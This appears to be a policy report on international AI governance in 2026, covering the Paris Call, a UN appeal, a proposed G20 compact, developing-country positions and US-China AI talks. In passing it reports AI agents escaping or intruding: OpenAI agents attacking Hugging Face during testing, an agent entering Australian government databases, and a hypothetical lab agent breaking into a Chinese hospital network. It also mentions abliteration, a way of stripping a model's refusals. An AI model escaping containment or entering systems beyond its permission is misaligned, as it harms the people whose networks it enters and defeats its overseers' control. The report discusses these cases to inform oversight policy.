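Incentives could explain much of this difference. Diplomats addressing developing countries have reason to talk about access, and companies competing on price and speed have reason to say little about danger, so their public statements may not reflect what they believe in private. The difference matters because a Chinese diplomat's commitment to human control changes nothing at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI until a regulator makes it a requirement. Until then, each company largely decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to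 publish.

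## What do European countries and other middle powers propose?

Middle powers are affected by models that they did not build and whose developers they mostly cannot control. Their leaders have asked for early warning when something goes wrong, access to models, shared tests, and a say in decisions that others now make for them.

The wish for early warning has become more urgent. In September 2026, Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The transcript, which the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, also quotes a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great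 uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

Two months earlier, Burnham had told the UN General Assembly that common standards should give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He makes a democratic case for having a say, arguing in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

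### Binding rules or technical cooperation

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, so the EU can influence foreign developers without their governments' agreement. The EU also seeks firmer rules through diplomacy. In September 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, signed an international appeal for mandatory testing before deployment.

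Britain, Canada and Japan have no comparable law and have focused more on shared testing. According to Out-Law News, they joined seven other countries and the EU at the 2023 Bletchley summit in an arrangement with developers for government agencies to test new models before and after release. The 2024 Seoul Declaration, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, supported new AI safety institutes and networks between them. South Korea took part in both efforts but has since passed a binding law with small fines.

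Technical cooperation suits countries whose laws differ, and it has continued even though the United States has turned against global governance. British and American testers still examine models together, but only with developers' consent.

Britain intends to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its main binding proposal for now is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover data centres and essential services such as hospitals and power companies, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

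This order is defensible because a British law could not reach most frontier developers. But it could reach at least Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Britain also weakens its position by asking other countries to accept independent checks that it does not require at home.

The allies have disagreed about international texts too. Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration of February 2025, which France had sponsored, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Those objections were compatible with wanting stronger action on dangerous models. The United States also refused to sign, but it objected mainly to excessive regulation.

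### The appeal launched at the General Assembly

Finland and Norway led the broadest new coalition of the September 2026 General Assembly. Their one-page appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), launched on 21 September with the support of von der Leyen and leaders from 20 countries. These countries included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan also signed, having already joined both the American supply-chain coalition and China's new AI organisation.

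The appeal makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
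- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The appeal asks companies to put "mandatory" tests in their own protocols, but it does not ask governments to require them by law. The proposed institution would convene states when a model became dangerous, but the text gives it no power to stop the model. Even so, few governments had previously endorsed an institution with any role in verification.

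France did not sign at the launch, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported, and neither did Britain, Japan or South Korea. France and Britain had their own projects. Macron hosted a meeting in Paris seven weeks after the launch, and Burnham announced a plan for the G20 in his UN speech.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

Fewer governments support the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but companies signed it too. Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

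Six governments signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already backed the September appeal. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also names four supporters from civil society, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero.

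The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which appeared the next day, has a different list of signatories that includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but not Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, focused on loss of control and on misuse, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A country without its own testers could then compare models from different developers. But the text does not define "non-sensitive", and Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings show how much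 a developer may want to withhold.

**Safety standards.** The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. They also accept those authorities' oversight and independent evaluation throughout a model's life. This is the strongest language in the text, but its effect depends on what each country's authorities require. The promise adds little in a country such as Canada, which has no binding standards for frontier developers.

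**Outside testing.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already chooses its evaluators and controls what they publish could keep doing both. The five governments that signed both texts asked for mandatory testing in September but accepted much weaker language in November, when the companies that would have to carry out the promise were also signing.

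**Shutdown mechanisms.** Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models. This commitment lacks the qualifier "where appropriate" and expressly covers training and internal use, so it would have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during testing. However, it covers only operations within a developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that other people run. The text also does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism, and it gives governments no right to demand a shutdown.

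For open-weight models, developers only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove safeguards. The text mentions abliteration, which alters a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The signatories don't explain how they would reduce this danger while keeping the benefits of open weights for research and innovation, though they want to do both.

**Management and liability.** Developers recognise the importance of continuous risk management, live monitoring for new capabilities, and protection for researchers who report problems. They also commit to working on a governance structure with independent oversight. Governments recognise that their laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Such laws would help a country in Australia's position, but no government promises to pass one.

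The Paris Call describes rapid alert systems for AI incidents as essential, but its operative wording is much more cautious. Signatories only "recognize the value" of improving existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information, and they will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The Call specifies which kinds of incident it covers, chiefly serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, but not who should receive the reports, how quickly, or what happens if a signatory fails to report.

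Governments commit to offering secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers with reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. This is one of the few promises a signatory could carry out alone and soon.

The published versions also differ by one word. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include verification among the subjects on which participants want immediate results, but the Canadian text leaves it out. None of the three texts describes how to verify that a signatory has kept its promises.

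### Is a small voluntary group worth having?

The French AI safety group CeSIA says that the Paris Call has little force. The text supports that criticism, because it contains no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. In one respect it is weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included a promise by companies to hold back models that were too risky. Google, Meta and three Chinese developers signed the Seoul commitments but not the Paris Call. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, also questioned how anyone would enforce the new promises and how much they could achieve without the United States and China.

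A small group can start work without waiting for the United States or China. A standard format for test results would be useful even if only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral adopted it, and other developers might find it awkward to publish less. Governments can also join later, as Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone apparently did within a day.

Experience supports this argument more for testing than for restraint. After the voluntary arrangement made at Bletchley, Britain and the United States jointly tested several models. But several companies broke the promises they made in Seoul, and Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause. Companies have reason to accept outside testing when it helps them find flaws, but a voluntary promise to stop becomes hard to keep just when it matters. The Paris Call is therefore more likely to produce better information about models than to stop a dangerous one.

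### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States at a summit in Miami in December 2026. Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, based on four principles, which he calls guardrails:

1. People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
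3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those without a testing institute of their own. The latest British budget set aside another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

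The compact has much in common with the two texts from the autumn, but it would need the agreement of a very different group.

| | September appeal | Paris Call | Proposed Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Leaders of 20 countries and the Commission president at launch | Six governments and ten companies on the first day | Britain, which is seeking agreement in the G20 |
| Outside testing | Compulsory before deployment, under companies' own protocols | Where appropriate | Independent experts check risk management |
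| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Signatories explore a new mechanism | Developers report quickly |
| Stopping a model | No specific promise | Developers build shutdown mechanisms | People must be able to intervene |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None | None so far |

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a summary of a Politico analysis. The comparison is limited because Brown's counterparts had already suffered a crisis and wanted help to end it, whereas the Trump administration thinks that caution about AI itself threatens prosperity.

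In New York, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump had told the same audience a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Burnham has since made his proposal easier for Washington to accept. He told the parliamentary committee that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and credited Trump with the word "guardrails". Enikos reports that Britain will first seek consensus on technical standards, which the United States accepts more readily than an international regulator.

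The fourth principle could be harder to agree on than it looks. Developers cannot keep open-weight models away from people who would misuse them, yet China and the United States both promote open models abroad. Britain may face objections from both countries if it proposes limits on publishing highly capable models, but if it avoids the subject, the principle will cover only models that developers keep on their own servers.

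In October, Burnham's own government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Burnham admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. He now chairs a new cabinet committee on AI.

### What can middle powers bargain with?

Access to the European market is the strongest leverage any of these countries has. A company that wants to sell its model in the EU must comply with the AI Act or risk substantial fines. But a developer can also delay its European launch or stay out of the market. In 2024, Meta withheld some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Such a decision would also hurt Europeans, and it would not prevent accidents with the model elsewhere.

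A few countries supply equipment, memory or materials needed to make advanced AI chips, and could in theory make sales conditional on safety rules. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and Japanese firms supply essential materials. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports to China at Washington's urging, but has never tried anything similar against the United States. Washington could retaliate, because ASML's machines contain American components. A ban would also work slowly, because existing data centres would keep running.

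Data centres give these countries less leverage. A host government can set conditions for the centres on its territory, but most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China.

Expertise is more useful to middle powers when they offer it than when they threaten to withhold it. Researchers can move to another country, but an experienced testing institute takes years to build. American officials and developers already work with Britain's institute because it finds problems they want to know about. This gives Britain some influence over how people test models, but none over whether developers act on the results.

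Dependence on American models limits all of these assets. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same speech in which he pushed for global rules. A government that relies on American models to defend its hospitals and ministries can't easily threaten the companies that supply those models. The hold on Anthropic's models in June also showed that Washington could withdraw them at any time.

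Some countries are trying to reduce this dependence. Canada plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which Nichols calls a national champion. But Cohere and France's Mistral are still behind the frontier, so they are only partial substitutes. Chinese open-weight models are another option. They also give middle powers some leverage with the US government, which wants other countries to buy American technology. However, a government's threat to switch to Chinese models is credible only if it is willing to use them for sensitive work.

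Middle powers would have more influence if they combined these assets. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that they increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. Developers would find it difficult to ignore a joint demand for incident alerts backed by the EU's market, British testing and the chip supply chain. The signatures so far give little evidence of such a plan. Germany and the European Commission backed the September appeal but were not on the early lists for the Paris Call. France and Britain did the reverse, and South Korea was on neither.

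## What do developing countries want from AI governance?

Most developing countries have less to bargain with than middle powers do. They have no frontier developer, no experienced testing institute and no part in making advanced chips, so their governments tend to ask first for access to the technology and a voice in the rules. The South Centre, an organisation of developing-country governments, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warns that countries without their own AI capabilities could come to depend on foreign systems, including some trained on their national data.

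Developing countries have a practical reason for this order of priorities. About 2.2 billion people are still offline. A government trying to connect its clinics to the internet gains little in the short run from a rule on how companies in California train AI models, and it could not enforce such a rule.

Some governments also have reason to expect that controls will be used against them. The Biden administration's diffusion framework, since repealed, would have set AI chip quotas for about 150 countries, according to *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a report by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. American officials justified the framework on security grounds, but it would have worked like a trade barrier for a country that wanted to build a data centre.

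### What the UN consultation can show

The consultation before the UN's Geneva dialogue of July 2026 is the most widely quoted evidence of these priorities, and it drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, helped to run the process.

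Anyone could submit a written response. The form, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its own submission, listed seven themes set by the General Assembly. Respondents could tick up to four and had 300 words to explain their choice. The themes were capacity-building; "safe, secure and trustworthy AI"; human rights; transparency and human oversight; open-source AI; compatibility between countries' rules; and the wider social and economic effects of AI.

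The ranking appears to come from counting these ticks. Respondents did not rank their four themes, so a government that ticked both capacity-building and safety counted equally towards each. Because the ITU announced the order without the totals, readers can't tell whether capacity-building led narrowly or by a wide margin.

The question was also ambiguous, because it asked which themes reflected a respondent's priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The OECD said its selection reflected what it could contribute. A ministry that trains civil servants might have ticked capacity-building for the same reason, even if it worried more about something else.

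The consultation shows that governments as a group differ from the other respondents. Because the published ranking puts all governments in one group, it can't show whether poor countries care less about safety than rich ones. It is even weaker evidence of governments' views on frontier models, since "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" could mean preventing an AI agent from escaping its developer or stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

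Much of the disagreement may be between governments and campaigners in the same countries. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The GSA (2026), a civil-society coalition from the Global South, wanted the UN to work out how to impose moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, a stronger control than most governments have proposed. But the respondents were self-selected, and several civil-society organisations told the Global Network Initiative that they had no chance to engage.

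### The 118 countries outside

There is firmer evidence that many countries lack a voice. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts appointed by the secretary-general, examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and seven belonged to all. The initiatives included the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's treaty, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

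Part of this gap was unavoidable. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no more than seven countries could have belonged to all of them. The count also measures membership rather than influence, since a country can sign a declaration that others have already drafted.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Only 75 UN members had belonged to any of the seven initiatives, so more than 80 of the countries attending must have come from outside all of them. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion in which some participants saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it too abstract.

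The developing countries that speak most often about AI are mostly not among the 118 that were left out. India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Their views differ a good deal from one another and can't be taken to represent those of the 118.

### Five governments, five approaches

| Country | What it asks of developers | What it wants from other governments | AI law |
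|---|---|---|---|
| India | Regulate themselves and disclose information voluntarily | Investment and secure technology supplies | No general law |
| Brazil | Assess the risks of their systems, under a proposed law | Governance through the UN | Bill, not passed by July 2026 |
| Kenya | Test models before release and admit independent evaluators | Shared incident reports and trusted evaluations | Bill, not passed by July 2026 |
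| United Arab Emirates | Follow a non-binding charter; it also backs testing before release | Reliable access to advanced chips | No general law |
| Vietnam | Classify systems by risk and report serious incidents | Cooperation on technology and skills | In force since March 2026 |

**India** has focused mainly on making AI cheaper to build and use. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, it reported 38,000 graphics processors in service and 24,000 more on the way, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*. The government subsidises computing for priority uses and wants models that work in many languages, so they can deliver public services where officials are scarce. In November 2025, its IT ministry issued guidelines concluding that India did not yet need a separate AI law. The Takshashila Institution reported that India was still setting up its AI Governance Group and its AI safety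 institute. India works through the G20 and the AI summits, and in November 2026 it also joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. Its approach to developers is fairly close to the American one.

**Brazil** wants more AI law at home and a stronger UN. Its leaders argued in New Delhi that only the UN can govern AI in a way that includes everyone and serves development. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would require companies to assess high-risk systems and would allow fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. Brazil favors the UN, but it also signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is outside the UN system.

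**Kenya** has gone further than most developing countries in supporting checks on frontier models. It joined the international network of testing institutes at its launch in November 2024, as the only African member. In September 2026 it backed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for mandatory testing and wider access to expertise. Kenya's own mandatory rules on risk assessment are still only in a bill, so it supports a stricter rule for foreign developers than it can yet apply at home.

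The African Union adopted a non-binding continental AI strategy in 2024. Faveri and Bhasin compared three regional strategies with the national strategies of member countries and found that the African Union's matched most closely, ahead of the EU's. This suggests that African governments broadly agree on goals, though not necessarily because the Union persuaded them, since several countries had written their strategies first. Neither the strategy nor this agreement gives the Union any power over developers.

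**The United Arab Emirates** has a different problem from the others, because it can afford the chips but needs American export licences to import the best ones. It has joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition. Its 2024 AI charter sets out principles such as safety and human oversight but no penalties. The Emirates also likes forums where it can lead. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) records that the head of its telecommunications regulator co-chaired an ITU meeting on AI governance with France's AI envoy. Like Kenya, the Emirates signed the September appeal, while neighbouring Bahrain chose the Paris Call instead.

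**Vietnam** was outside all seven initiatives in the UN's count, yet it has one of the few general AI laws in the developing world. Its National Assembly passed the law in December 2025. Companies must classify their systems into three risk levels, and high-risk systems must be assessed before use. The law also sets up a fund for developing AI, which makes growth and control parts of one policy. Vietnam joined the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Singapore, also in Southeast Asia but much richer, still relies on voluntary guidance.

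Poverty alone doesn't predict a government's position. Vietnam is poorer than the United Arab Emirates but has the stricter law. India has far more technical talent than Kenya but asks less of developers. These governments all refuse to discuss oversight without also discussing who gets the technology.

### Would safety rules shut out latecomers?

The main argument against strict rules is that their fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Suppose that testing a model properly costs $1 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the test, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 20%. Established companies also help write the rules and can propose their existing practices. The OECD warned that inconsistent definitions, risk categories and reporting rules between countries raise costs and may slow the spread of useful AI, particularly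 for small firms and public services.

Current frontier AI laws largely avoid this problem because their heaviest duties apply only to the largest models or developers. A start-up in Nairobi or São Paulo that adapts another developer's model for a local language falls far below those thresholds.

The argument is much stronger against rules on who may obtain chips or models. If states needed certified regulation to import advanced chips, as Belfield suggests, a poor country might be shut out because it can't afford the regulators. A ban on publishing highly capable open-weight models would also hurt countries that rely on them. India has refused for decades to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that froze countries' current ranking in AI would face the same complaint.

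*Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by campaigners at the Global Digital Justice Forum, proposes borrowing the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from environmental law. Every country would have duties, but those that are richest and most responsible for the problem would do more. For frontier AI, this could mean that the United States and China had to test models, while countries that only use them had to report what went wrong. The principle would be harder to apply if a developing country gained a frontier developer of its own. A dangerous model is just as dangerous when it is trained in a poorer country, so lighter duties would have to depend on what a developer can do, and no state could be guaranteed them permanently.

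### Failures that nobody notices

The opposing argument is that poorer countries need oversight most because they are least able to notice when it has failed. Few developers test thoroughly in the languages in which models are most prone to unsafe answers, and local authorities often can't do that testing themselves. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes discussions in which participants saw an urgent need to close gaps in countries' ability to test AI systems.

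Security raises the same problem. An OpenAI agent got into a health database in Australia, which has a well-funded cybersecurity agency. A ministry with few access logs and nobody to read them might never discover a similar intrusion. Incident databases would then be misleading, because most reports would come from countries that are good at detecting failures, and a country with no recorded incidents could be very safe or completely unprepared.

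Access to AI without oversight can add to its dangers. Aneja and Gupta criticise the Geneva dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is always desirable, and ask who profits from the spread of what they call a "brittle and risky technology". Their criticism applies better to some kinds of access than to others. Giving a hospital an untested diagnostic chatbot could harm patients, while giving the country's health ministry the computing power and staff to test that chatbot would help protect them.

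The two arguments are mostly about different rules. Requiring a few very large developers to test their models protects citizens of latecomer countries and puts almost no burden on those countries. Restricting chips and open models hinders them a lot, and the benefits are less certain. A government can consistently support testing requirements while resisting these restrictions, as Kenya, South Africa and the Emirates roughly did when they signed the September appeal.

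### Can access be traded for oversight?

Since each side wants something from the other, a bargain looks possible. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed pairing a common framework for evaluating frontier models with one for capacity and access. A simple version could work between two countries. For example, Britain's institute could train a testing team in Kenya and share its results on new models. In return, Kenya could report serious incidents in an agreed format and tell the British testers how the models behave in Swahili.

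Public health offers a precedent. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed a framework under which countries share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential, and vaccine makers contribute money and promise part of their output in a pandemic. Indonesia won this partly because nobody else could supply the samples it was withholding.

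Incident reports give a country less leverage than virus samples did, because the developer of a closed model can already see how people use it. The reports would give more leverage when they cover open-weight models or harm that occurs outside the chatbot, such as when a patient follows bad advice.

A bargain would have to solve several other problems:

- **Timing.** A country can't report incidents until it can detect them, so the help has to come first. If rich countries waited for good reports before sending help, the poorest would never qualify.
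- **Delivery.** Britain can offer testing expertise but can't promise American chips or models. The United States could, but its hold on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly access can end.
- **Fairness.** If only poor countries had to report, the exchange would miss the most important information, which developers hold. A country that hosts a frontier developer should have to warn the others too.
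- **Candour.** A government might hide an embarrassing incident if it feared losing investment or access. Confidential reporting would reduce that fear, though it would also keep the public uninformed.

Help with testing is the easiest part to agree on, because it counts as both access and oversight. The Geneva co-chairs' summary called for building "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But existing aid isn't well designed for this. At the dialogue, UN officials presented a survey that found 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, with only 87 of the initiatives involving more than one body. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the session, records about 500 AI tools and about 500 research products but only about 150 entries for training and the reporting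 of results, although a tool is of limited use to a ministry with nobody trained to check it.

Money is another obstacle. Some groups, including CCG and GNI (2026) in their submission to the consultation, want a dedicated fund for capacity-building. In July, the ITU launched a commission that brings together leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. These companies could pay for a lot of training, but they also want to sell chips, computing and models to the same governments. Tanner and colleagues report that the commission's stated priority is to connect people who are offline, so funding for independent testing may have to come from elsewhere.

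Developing countries could start by using the power they already have as buyers of software for schools, hospitals and tax offices. Aneja and Gupta suggest helping them use procurement standards to demand more from companies. A health ministry could refuse to pay for a system until the supplier showed test results in the languages patients speak and agreed to report failures. A supplier might refuse to sell to one small country on those terms, but several countries could set the same conditions without a treaty and would be harder to ignore.

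## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover more of the technology than most agreements among larger groups of countries. By early December 2026, they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of these agreements imposes requirements on AI developers.

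### The nuclear understanding of 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, but China had not.

The understanding covered only the decision to use a weapon, not the AI systems that might detect an incoming missile or recommend a response, and it gave neither country a way to check on the other. But both governments included it in their official accounts of the meeting, in almost the same words. They have not done the same for everything they are said to have agreed in 2026.

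American and Chinese officials had also discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden.

### The September agreement

Talks resumed under President Trump as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. So the officials who negotiate tariffs also took charge of AI. They meet often, which helps, but they don't test models or defend computer networks.

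Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his name for AI, exactly where it was, and that China felt the same. The Chinese account of the talks, published by Xinhua, is more positive about cooperation. In it, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, work together to prevent misuse, and keep the technology under human control. He proposed no specific rules, so Trump may have been right that China was not asking for new ones.

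The two governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. Both texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but gave few details.

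### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the next meeting would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip.

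Bessent's two phrases differ in scope. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break a rule about all military decisions, but perhaps not a rule about major actions. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

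In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, published by Xinhua, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention military AI or the shared military commitment that Bessent described, whereas both governments' accounts included the nuclear understanding of 2024. China may well accept Bessent's version anyway, because its UN ambassador had said in September that humans should make the final decision when armed forces use AI.

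### Did they agree on "minimum guardrails"?

The report that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI comes from Trump. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he told NBC that both sides thought it would be good to have some minimum protections, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

The official texts do not support the report. Xinhua's account mentions only a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and does not mention guardrails. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) publicises an interview Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen, and is not an official account of the meeting. At most, the two leaders seem to have agreed that some protection would be desirable.

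It is also unconfirmed whether the round of the AI dialogue due in November took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks in Shenzhen about two months later, according to Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting there, so the two sides could have held the round then. But the Chinese account doesn't mention a round of the dialogue, and a column published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November still described it as scheduled for that month.

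### Where the two accounts differ

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Not in the September summary |
| Military decisions | Humans must be involved, according to Bessent | Not in the Shenzhen account, which calls for human control of AI in general |
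| Guardrails | Trump said both sides favoured a minimum | Not in the Shenzhen account |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's official summary still used "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting used the Chinese term for "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's words, and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's.

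This could cause practical problems. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so an official who read the American text literally might conclude that no "SI incident" had ever happened. The White House evidently means something broader. But "AI incident" could cover anything from an escaped agent to a chatbot that leaks a customer's address, and officials on both ends of the channel would need to know which incidents to report.

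### How an alert might work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment at a laboratory in California and gets into the network of a hospital group in Guangdong. A similar incident occurred in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into the government's health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

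Several things would have to happen before a warning reached China:

1. Somebody notices. The laboratory might find unusual activity in its logs, or the hospital might discover an intruder. If neither is watching closely, nobody sends an alert.
2. Somebody works out where the agent came from. The laboratory can check its own records. The hospital may see only traffic from rented servers in a third country, and could reasonably suspect American spies.
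3. The laboratory tells the US government, because the channel connects governments and not companies. No federal law requires this, and any report under California's law would go to the state's emergency office.
4. Officials in Washington decide that the event is serious enough to report, and somebody in Beijing receives the message and believes it.

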